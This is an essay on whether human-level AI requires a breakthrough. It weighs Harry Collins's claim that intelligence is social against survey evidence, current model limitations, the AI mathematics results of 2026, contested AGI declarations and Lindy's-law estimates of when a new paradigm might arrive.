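# Does human-level AI need a breakthrough, and is the obstacle social rather than in the individual mind?

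## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried since the 1950s to build machines that think as well as people do, and they disagree about how much work remains. Some expect bigger and better-trained versions of existing systems to be enough. Others think an idea is still missing, and usually look for it within the single machine, such as a better memory or a better model of the physical world. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who spent some 45 years studying gravitational-wave physicists, argues instead that human intelligence belongs to societies and that a brain on its own does not have it. On his account, engineers who try to copy a brain are copying the wrong thing.

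Collins made this claim most bluntly in an interview with Justin Richards for the British Computer Society. He divides AI into six levels, and he did not think it would reach the third "by the current means". That would take a breakthrough, and he doubted anyone would make one until people saw that "the problem is not in the brain but to make social machines".

The interview was about *Artifictional Intelligence* (Collins, 2018), which defends two theses, both quoted on Conversational Leadership's web page of quotations, *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*. The first is that a computer must take a full place in ordinary human society before it can speak a natural language fluently, pass a severe Turing test and have the whole of human-like intelligence. (In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.)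 The second is that step-by-step improvement of existing techniques will never give a computer that place.

Together, the theses imply that step-by-step improvement will not produce human-like intelligence. They do not imply the last part of what Collins told Richards, that the breakthrough must come from people who already see the problem as social. That claim is about how inventions happen and needs its own support. In the same interview, Collins came closest to supporting it by remarking that people do not know how they manage to be so sensitive to context, and asking how they could then build a machine that is.

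### The six levels

Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, gave a simplified version of the book's scale.

| Level | Collins's name for it | What belongs there | Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Engineered intelligence | Machines that control things, from washing machines to power stations | People rarely think to ask |
| II | Asymmetrical prostheses | Devices that do a job a person once did, while people make good their mistakes | Might pass an easy one |
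| III | Symmetrical culture-consumers | Machines that make good people's mistakes as well as people make good theirs | Passes a demanding one |
| IV | Humanity-challenging culture-consumers | Machines with the abilities of level III that work in broadly the way people do | Passes a demanding one |
| V | Autonomous human-like society | Groups of machines that develop human-like cultures of their own | Passes a demanding one |
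| VI | Autonomous alien society | Machines with a non-human kind of intelligence | Nobody would know what to ask |

Collins did not much care where level I ends and level II begins, but he called the step from level II to level III huge and placed the AI of 2020 just below it.

Levels II and III differ in who does the "repair", his word for what a listener does with a mumbled or half-finished sentence. The listener works out from the situation what the speaker must have meant, usually without noticing the effort. People do the same for machines. Someone who is 69 inches tall and wants the figure in centimetres keys 69 × 2.54 into a calculator and gets 175.26. A person's height changes slightly with each breath, so the user reads the answer as 175, but still credits the calculator with the arithmetic. At level II, people do all the repair. At level III, the machine must also repair what people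 say, with as much sensitivity to context as they bring to its output, which requires it to understand social situations as well as they do.

Collins's favourite example is a trophy that would not fit a suitcase "because it was too small". A French translator has to work out what "it" refers to, because the French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine, and only someone who knows about trophies and suitcases can do so. Google Translate got it wrong when Collins tried it. Seth Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book, describes a more sociological test. Collins had the program translate "I field at short leg", a remark about a position in cricket, into other languages and back into English. The sentence came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers play cricket, but from French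 it came back as "I plant with short leg".

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human, is still in the bottom two levels because skill at games does not count toward a higher one. Collins wrote that to show level III ability in April 2020, it would have had to make small talk about the pandemic before its opening move.

Level III also needs a harder test than the usual Turing test. In The Conversation's *Turing test why it still matters*, Collins objected that Turing had allowed only five minutes and had not specified that the judge and the human player must share a culture, which the machine must then try to emulate. He wanted machines measured against the top few percent of copy-editors, on questions that turn on knowledge of the world. This matters because language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further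 to answer, reason and act, now pass the ordinary test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in May 2026, also contains a result that supports Collins, because it shows that the ordinary test does not measure a grasp of culture. Judges took ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mimics a psychotherapist, for the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model that had no instructions to play a persona, 21% of the time. Many of the judges who picked ELIZA did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

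Collins thought level III was out of reach partly because the systems learned from text. When someone invented the trophy sentence, nobody had written down on the internet what everyone knows about trophies and suitcases. Programmers could fix a system's handling of that sentence, or any other, once a critic had pointed it out, but new ones would keep appearing because language and society keep changing. In September 2020 Collins learned that machines were getting about 90% of similar puzzles right. He replied that people get nearly all of them, and he took the remaining gap for a difference in kind that engineers were covering up with patches. That reply looks weaker now, since a gap of ten points is the kind that gradual improvement closes. It is harder to dismiss his wider requirement that a machine at level III be able to absorb any culture it is placed in, non-Western ones as readily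 as Western ones, as a child can.

He was also less certain than his theses suggest. In 2021 he allowed that the deep learning community might reach human-level AI through a huge increase in artificial brain capacity, or "maybe not". Deep learning, the subject of the book, is the training of neural networks with many layers, so he was conceding that scaling up the existing technique could conceivably be enough.

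### Human-level AI, current methods, breakthrough, bottleneck

*Human-level AI* is AI that can do the range of intellectual work people can do. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It overlaps with level III but is not the same. A machine could conceivably do a lawyer's or a chemist's work even though a good copy-editor could tell within an hour that it was a machine. Collins would expect human-level AI and level III to go together, because he holds that fluency in a group's language brings an understanding of what the group does. Baum doubts that language ranks so high among the skills AI needs.

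*Current methods* train large neural networks on human data and then by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and software adjusts it towards those that earn reward. Developers give the resulting models tools, have them reason at length, and run them in teams of agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps. This is much more than "the current means" covered in 2018, so anyone who holds Collins to his forecast has to say which set of methods it refers to.

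A *breakthrough* is a new idea that more computing power, more data and gradual refinement of current methods would not produce. The definition is imprecise because engineers often reach new ideas through many small refinements, and honest observers can then disagree about whether the result was a breakthrough.

A *bottleneck* is the factor that limits progress, so improving other factors helps little until it is eased. Collins claims that society is the bottleneck, and that better artificial brains will help little until machines can join a society. A weaker claim is that social learning would help a great deal, but other routes would also lead to human-level AI. Much of the evidence people cite for Collins's claim supports only the weaker one.

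Collins's levels are easy to confuse with scales that rank systems by performance. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a well-known scale in 2023 that grades a system by the share of skilled adults it matches or beats. A "competent" system does as well as at least half of them, and a "superhuman" one outdoes them all. Each grade has a narrow and a general form. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* describes a different ordering, which needs no definition of intelligence. In it, machines on a higher rung can learn functions that machines on a lower rung cannot.

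Collins grades a machine by its relation to human society. AlphaZero counts as superhuman narrow AI on the DeepMind scale but is near the bottom of Collins's. An ordinary adult who can follow a mumbled joke has what level III requires. Levels III and IV differ only in mechanism, not in performance, and level V concerns what a group of machines can do over generations. Collins thought machines would need human-like bodies to reach level V, though a single machine might pick up a culture through language alone. On this scale, a high exam score, or even a proof of a famous theorem, does not by itself put a system at level III. A system that fails Collins's test might still be able to do most of the work people do.

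### The argument in steps

Collins never numbered his premises, but the argument in the book, the article and the interview comes to this:

1. Human intelligence is collective. People draw most of what they know from the groups in which they grow up and work.
2. Fluent language is the best sign of it, because nobody can be fluent without a grasp of social context.
3. A machine can get that grasp only by taking a full part in a society.
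4. Gradual improvement of current techniques will not enable a machine to take a full part.
5. So gradual improvement will not give a machine human-like intelligence, and somebody must make a breakthrough.
6. Nobody can build this capacity into a machine without understanding how people come by it.
7. So the breakthrough will come only from people who see that the task is to build social machines.

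The fifth follows from the first four. Applying the conclusion to human-level AI requires one more premise, that a machine without human-like intelligence could not do the range of human intellectual work. Collins did not need this premise because his subject was the reproduction of human intelligence, but anyone who uses his argument to predict what AI will be able to do does need it.

The argument also conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether anything is missing from current methods, whether the missing part, if there is one, is social, and whether people must understand it before they can build it.

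Many critics agree with Collins that AI is missing something but disagree about what it is. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wanted to combine deep learning with older techniques and add a large stock of explicit knowledge about the physical world and common sense. Collins replied that this would build in one culture's picture of the world, whereas people can learn many. Chris Timms (2018), in *Computer says*, a short review of Collins's book, complained that Collins explained everything with sociology and left out motivation, learning mechanisms and the evolution of intelligent behaviour, where the missing piece might lie.

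The social answer depends on the premise that a machine must take a full part in society, and specialist opinion has leaned against that premise. Baum and two co-authors asked experts in AGI whether such a system would need a physical robot body, a virtual one, or only a minimal connection through text or voice. Most thought the minimal connection would probably be enough. However, the survey dates from around 2010 and was about bodies rather than participation in society. A machine could take part in people's lives to a degree by conversing with them every day through text alone.

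Collins's own work contains evidence against the view that AI builders must understand socialisation before they can reproduce it. Socialisation is the process of becoming fluent in a group's language and judgements by taking part in its life. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins wrote that language models come nearer to reproducing this process than any earlier AI, and that AI builders have not noticed that they need machines capable of it. If both are true, people who had not understood the problem made the largest advance on it so far. Parents also socialise their children without a theory of how it works. Collins could fairly reply that parents start with a human brain, and that people who raised chimpanzees among humans, with much the same care, did not get them very far with language. But that reply implies that socialisation depends partly on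 the individual brain.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Alan Turing made a version of the social claim before the field of AI had a name. In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report unpublished in his lifetime, he observed that a person develops no intellectual power in isolation and has to spend some twenty years absorbing other people's techniques. That person may then make a few discoveries and pass them on. Turing therefore described the search for new techniques as "carried out by the human community as a whole", but he did not take this as a reason for pessimism about machines.

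In books from the 1960s and 1970s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the programs of the day, which followed rules that people had written out. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* summarizes his objection that computers have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. Collins adopted the cultural part of this objection but thought Dreyfus had made too much of the body, since people born with severe physical disabilities still become fluent speakers. Dreyfus's mistaken forecast about chess is also a warning to other critics. He predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster, because no machine could search the tree of possible moves to its end. But a machine had to search only a little further than people had supposed.

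Collins (1990), in *Artificial experts*, made the social claim against the "expert systems" of that period, for which programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their rules. He argued that these systems were limited because nobody can put into symbols what every member of a community knows. That argument does not apply to neural networks, since nobody has to write the knowledge down for them. By 2024 Collins was objecting instead that language models get their socialisation from the internet and not from human societies. An unfriendly reader will call this moving the goalposts, but Collins has at least said that if a machine passes a suitably demanding Turing test without tricks, he will be "delighted" and will agree that somebody has simulated human intelligence. He also thinks it is useful for outsiders to say that engineers will "never" manage something without a particular ingredient,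 because everyone learns something if the outsiders turn out to be wrong.

Others have since reached the social claim in their own ways. *How could we make a social robot?*, a 2023 paper, calls human intelligence "inherently collective" and compares people to termites, each adding a little to a structure that none of them understands. It argues against imitating one person's mind first and working out later how that mind should deal with others.

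As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are language models that work as agents, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them.

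## How far current methods have got and what may be missing

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of the AI researchers who responded thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. They shared Collins's doubt about current methods, though not necessarily his reasons. The survey accompanied a study by 24 experienced researchers, which AAAI (2025) published in March.

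The question's wording can be read in several ways. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, kept close to it, describing a question about whether "scaling up" current approaches could lead to AGI. TechSpot took it to mean adding computing power and data to existing models, and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* took it to mean scaling up language models. A researcher could think that more computing power and data would never be enough, but still expect success from reasoning training combined with agents and tools. Reasoning training rewards a model for right answers reached through long working-out. Whether that researcher should have answered "unlikely" depends on whether reasoning and agents count as scaling.

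In early 2025, reasoning models could have counted as either a current approach or a new one. Companies were releasing the first of them while the panel worked, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and the panel's chapter on reasoning treats them as one of several attempts to make plausible answers reliable. So the 76% may include both people who would call the systems of 2026 a product of current approaches and people who would say those systems needed the new ideas that were missing when they answered.

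Most of the 475 respondents also worked outside the companies that build the largest models. Universities were the main affiliation for 67% of them and corporate research for 19%, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a body, where the panel warned about self-selection. The 76% may therefore describe only the people who cared enough about AGI to answer. The majority could still be right, and company researchers have a bias of their own, because predictions that AGI is near help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending (Fortune, 2025).

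The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, which asked a standing panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 when AGI will come, but not how. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the middle estimate of the date if that happens. These forecasts are compatible with the AAAI result, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 may be counting on several ideas that nobody has had yet.

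### What a single system may lack

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel for the AAAI study found that AI systems could not learn continuously, had no structured memory of past episodes, planned badly over long periods, and were weak at causal reasoning and at understanding physical reality. These are all faults in the individual machine, and an engineer could in principle fix them without considering society.

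Several shortcomings of current models stem from the way developers build them. Developers freeze a model's parameters after training, as the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out. The parameters are the billions of numbers that determine how strongly each unit in the network affects the others, and they hold everything the model has learned.

A model with frozen parameters learns nothing lasting from its work. It can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same numbers. An employee who began every day as if it were the first would never become a senior one. The obvious remedy is to go on training, and that runs into what engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Each training step moves the parameters θ in the direction that reduces error on the examples at hand:

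θ ← θ − η∇L_new(θ)

Here L_new is the error on the new material and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in the rule refers to the old material, and the same parameters serve many skills, so a model that goes on training only on Portuguese contracts can get worse at arithmetic. One remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. Another is to add a penalty to the error, λ Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)², which pulls each parameter back towards its old value θ_i*. F_i measures how much the old skills relied on that parameter, so the pull is stronger where they relied on it more. But the stronger the penalty, the less the model can learn.

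Lasting memory is a separate problem with an easier partial fix. While working, a model can use its context, which is the text of the conversation so far and any documents supplied. The standard design compares every piece of text in the context with every earlier piece, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. The context is also lost when the task ends. Developers work around these limits with retrieval, in which a program stores notes and documents, finds the passages closest in meaning to the task, and adds them to the context. *From AGI to ASI* calls the result "virtually infinite" working memory. That is a fair description for facts, but it fits skills less well, because reading even a complete record of a violinist's practice doesn't teach someone else to play.

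Even a simple kind of memory can greatly improve a model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments that an agent must explore without instructions, working out the goal and the rules. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% through a standard connection and 99.9% through one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Nearly all of the model's apparent limitation came from how the testers had connected it.

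The benchmark also bears on the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. A language model trains on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, while a child may pick up a word after hearing it a few times. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes up a related criticism from Marcus and Davis, who argued in 2019 that recognising statistical patterns does not give a machine robust "compositional" generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, someone who knows the word "twice" and has just learned what it means to "dax" can dax twice without another lesson.

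Yet Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, in environments that the designers meant to be unfamiliar. Marcus's side can answer that this performance required enormously expensive training, and that people reach it with a tiny fraction of the data. Both points are true, but a machine that is expensive to train might still do the work.

Yann LeCun has put the most stress on AI's weak understanding of the physical world. In early 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that just scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune reported. He favors adding a world model, a component that predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A machine with a good world model can compare the predicted results of different actions and choose the best one.

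Text may be a poor source for learning about causes. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argues that systems which only watch or read typically learn correlations, whereas a system that acts can test causes. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, and the quickest way to find that out is to push it. The chapter also says that a body is enough for learning causes but "not strictly necessary". ARC-AGI-3 offers limited support for that, since an agent has to work out how each environment responds to its actions, but it provides little evidence about whether the same agent could do a physical task such as loading a dishwasher.

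Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, thinks that AGI, if it comes, will combine neural networks with structured reasoning, according to IBM's *Beyond big models*. Many of the study's respondents leaned the same way, and 61.8% said that at least half of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that it works with explicit facts and rules. Rossi's example of neural networks' weakness, that they fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do, is out of date.

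None of these gaps necessarily requires a breakthrough. *From AGI to ASI* distinguishes "evolutions" of the current paradigm, which large research communities are already pursuing, from shifts to a new one, such as hardware modelled on biological neurons or initial training by reinforcement learning. According to the paper, human-level AI will probably need some of the evolutions, while the effects of the shifts remain speculative. On that view, ordinary refinement may well supply what is missing.

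*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of agent systems, argues that making single models bigger brings diminishing returns. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error L falls roughly as a power of the computing C used in training, L ≈ A·C^(−α), ignoring the part of the error that no model can remove. If α is 0.05, cutting the error by a tenth takes about eight times as much computing, and cutting it by another tenth takes eight times as much again. The arithmetic is correct, but prediction error is a poor measure of ability, because a small drop in it can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. The paper proposes systems of agents instead, which are already among current methods.

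A few authors think refining current methods will never be enough. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) argues that neural networks cannot produce AGI at any scale, and draws on two old philosophical arguments. In the Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook, which is supposed to show that following rules is not understanding. The other argument starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Some philosophers infer that human mathematicians, who can see that such statements are true, must be more than formal systems. Critics reply that nobody knows whether human reasoning is consistent. If either argument works, it rules out every computer program, including Collins's social machine, so it cannot support the claim that AI needs a breakthrough,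 social or otherwise.

Collins would recognise the first gap, the lack of continual learning. People become fluent through years of correction by others, but a model whose parameters are fixed cannot learn lastingly from correction. If continual learning is what is missing, then the engineers who look for the obstacle inside the model and Collins, a sociologist who looks for it outside, are partly describing the same problem.

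### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, models with these supposed defects solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, leading models struggled with arithmetic in 2023 and came close to the best secondary-school competitors in 2025. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. The disproof means that, for some fixed ε, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed this limit.

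At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten more problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its prices for an existing model. Willison (2026) noticed that the announcement omitted the number of problems the model had failed to solve.

An October count listed 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made some progress on roughly one in eleven. The company classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech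 and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

One of the October papers concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The nontrivial zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 says they are all on the centre line. Mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing region at the strip's edge. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry rules out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side.

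That record lasted about six weeks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis, found with internal versions of the company's model Claude.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by the start of December, dozens of open problems had been solved within a few months, some by AI alone and others by people who relied heavily on it. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, and most of the others were general proofs. The release therefore does not support the suspicion that AI does well mainly at hunting for counterexamples, where a machine can search widely and needs only one hit.

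Scores on set problems rose just as fast. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, the best model scored about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

Experts had not expected this so soon. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. One early success does not refute a 60% forecast, but few of these experts can have expected it within about a year. The AAAI respondents answered even earlier, so their judgement of what current methods could not do also deserves less weight.

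### Whether any of it was a breakthrough

A breakthrough could have happened in the way the companies built the models, or in the mathematics that the models wrote.

According to public accounts, the results came from familiar methods: a large language model, long reasoning and, for some results, a formal checker. The average October result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber gets. Leech and colleagues take this to rule out teams of 10,000 agents like those behind earlier results, though the zeta paper did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing. If they are right, most of the October results came from something much closer to one system working for a few hours than to a large group of agents.

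The companies keep most of the details private. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results, so the results could depend on an idea it hasn't announced. Rossi's camp can also claim some credit, because Lean, which checks the proofs the network finds, is a traditional symbolic system.

The answer changes if we compare current methods with those of 2018, when Collins made his forecast. Nobody then was training language models to reason at length by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning itself was decades old, so some observers will call this a new idea and others a refinement. If it was a breakthrough, it supports Collins's claim that the methods of 2018 were not enough. But it also counts against his view that only people who set out to build social machines would find the way forward, because it came from engineers who were trying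 to get better answers out of a single model.

The mathematical results vary in how new their ideas are. The zeta paper includes a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for a large class of optimisation problems, even approximate answers slightly better than those from a standard method are impractical to compute. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of the conjecture's proof from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards one for much of her career. She found in it a "completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the codes that specialists had been using. A computer had checked the proof in Lean, but no human yet appeared to understand it.

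So models whose parameters do not change between problems can find ideas that the leading specialists had missed. Finding such ideas therefore does not require continual learning or a grasp of the physical world, though these may be necessary for other things.

### Whether human-level AI already exists

Some people in the industry now think nothing is missing. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "for me personally, I do think we're there". AGI Society, which collected these remarks, observed that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

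The main evidence for their view is the breadth of Astra's abilities. Astra solved nearly all of a benchmark of research-level mathematics and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. It also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. No single person could match that range. Others had made the same claim earlier on much weaker evidence. *Position* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

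Marcus disagreed with Huang and pointed to a test he had designed with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. The test sets ten very different tasks and treats success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Sceptics can point to Astra's scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which both test agents on practical work. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, also warns that a near-perfect score on its benchmark does not prove AGI.

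AGI Society raised the subtler objection that adding up the feats of several models credits one machine with abilities it has not shown. Within days of Huang's remark, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found it and Astra had only put it into checkable form. The objection is sound if the claim is about Astra. But people routinely add up human abilities in the same way. No individual can do everything that "human-level" covers, so the phrase makes sense only if it refers to what people can do collectively, which is close to Collins's first premise.

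The disagreement is partly about what "AGI" means. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted. The Forecasting Research Institute gives its experts a strict definition, under which a system on sale to the public must outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Astra has not shown anything close to that, though it would easily meet a looser definition, such as beating an average adult at most written tasks.

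Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

*What General Intelligence Requires* argues that benchmarks test only some of what general intelligence needs, so a rising score is no evidence that a system has the rest. That is a fair warning to Huang and Brockman, but it is also a problem for their opponents, because nobody can show that machines lack the untested requirements until somebody builds a test for them.

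If human-level AI means AI that can do the range of intellectual work that people can do, the evidence as of late 2026 suggests that it does not yet exist. A system that fails about two in five items on a test of AI agents' work does not yet cover that range. This could change quickly, given how much FrontierMath results changed in 14 months.

### What mathematics shows about open-ended work

The proofs are evidence against some of the gaps on the AAAI list. The zeta paper is 199 pages long, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems cannot plan over long stretches. Success also doesn't depend entirely on having a computer check the work. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, describes how 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten difficult problems. Between them, four AI systems produced passing answers to seven of the ten.

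Proofs are weaker evidence about work in which nobody has yet stated the problem. OpenAI's model was given 4,000 problems that had already been stated, but good problems are hard to find. Tao (2026), one of the most prominent living mathematicians, points out that anyone can generate unlimited open problems, for instance by asking for a very distant digit of pi, and that almost none are worth attention because an answer would not lead to anything further. He compares the shortage of fruitful problems to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea.

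In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says that the theorem he ranks as his second best takes only a few pages of ordinary group theory to prove, once the preliminaries are right. In his view, the product of mathematics is understanding, and a count of theorems would miss most of what he had done. Litt (2026) expresses the same worry in *The End of Mathematics* through a story, which he avoids calling a prediction, where AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway.

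Progress is hard to measure, though the mathematicians who say so are defending their own trade and may be redefining the goal as whatever AI can't yet do. *Q* (2026), an August review of how far AI has sped up discovery, found that the number of new papers had doubled in some fields in under a year and that the value of the extra papers was hard to judge. It found a similar gap in computer security, where the number of known software flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers actually used. Open-ended work requires many such judgements about what matters and to whom, and it has no equivalent of Lean to settle them.

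Explaining a result to other people is also open-ended work, and the October papers did it badly. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. It used earlier results without explaining why they applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant or confusing. Collins would call this a failure of repair, since the writer had not worked out what its readers would need. Moshkovitz then asked Astra for a reasonable statement of what the central construction achieves, and Astra assembled one from claims scattered across the paper.

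## How long a missing breakthrough would take

People who think current methods lack something essential often conclude that human-level AI must be far off. That conclusion requires an estimate of how long the missing idea will take to arrive, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave one in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*.

Alexander supposes the sceptics are right that an idea is missing and asks how big it would have to be. He lists the landmarks on the road to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with extra layers between input and output) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and long reasoning in 2024. In his account, human-level AI will branch off somewhere along this history, and the earlier it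 does, the more researchers will have to reinvent. He thinks the branch probably comes no earlier than deep learning, because the brain is itself a neural network and deep learning is a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. Sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong later, with the transformer.

Alexander estimates when the next advance will come using "Lindy's Law", a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally large advance in about nine more years, and one as large as deep learning in about sixteen. He also gives a 25% chance that the first will come within three years, and a 25% chance that the second will come within five. Many people expect language models alone to reach human-level AI about that soon, so in his view the need for a new paradigm doesn't justify putting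 off worry about AI.

### The waiting-time rule

The numbers come from a short calculation. Suppose that advances of a given size arrive at random, at a steady rate of λ per year, and that nobody knows λ. If the last one came *a* years ago, high rates have become hard to believe, because a rate of λ leaves a gap that long with probability e^(−λa). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, start from a spread of possible rates that is the same whether one counts in days or years. With one advance on the record, the updated probability density for λ is a·e^(−aλ). Averaging over it gives the chance of waiting more than *t* further years:

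P(wait > t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · a·e^(−aλ) dλ = a/(a + t)

The median wait is t = a, where a/(a + t) equals one half. There is a 25% chance that the wait has ended by t = a/3, where a/(a + t) equals three quarters.

| Last advance of the size required | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
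| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The right-hand column matters as much as the one Alexander stresses. Anyone who accepts the rule for a transformer-sized advance, whether a sceptic or Alexander, must allow both a 25% chance of success by 2029 and a 25% chance of nothing before 2053. The average wait is infinite, because a/(a + t) shrinks too slowly for the area under it to be finite. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the median and average remaining time cannot both always equal the time elapsed, so anyone using the rule has to choose between them. The figures here use the median.

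Under the rule, every year without an advance lengthens the expected wait. Ord explains that this happens because the forecaster learns that the rate is probably low, even if the process itself hasn't changed.

Ord also describes another derivation of the rule, by Richard Gott, who assumed that the present is a random moment in the life of whatever one is observing. In 1993 Gott gave 95% ranges for how much longer the 44 plays then on Broadway would run, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within their ranges. This success is less impressive given how wide the ranges are, from one thirty-ninth of the time elapsed to 39 times as long. For the next transformer-sized advance, the range is 12 weeks to 351 years from now.

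### How much one interval can show

The rule is safest for someone who knows nothing else, and Ord warns that any further knowledge should change the answer. For example, someone who always guesses that people have as many years left as they have already lived will guess too high as often as too low, but will expect a child of five to die at ten and a woman of ninety to reach 180. Alexander accepts the restriction. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommended the rule only "in conditions of true ignorance", for people who reject every detailed model of AI progress. Most sceptics about language models don't claim to be that ignorant. They have views about what is missing and how hard it is, which the rule doesn't take into account.

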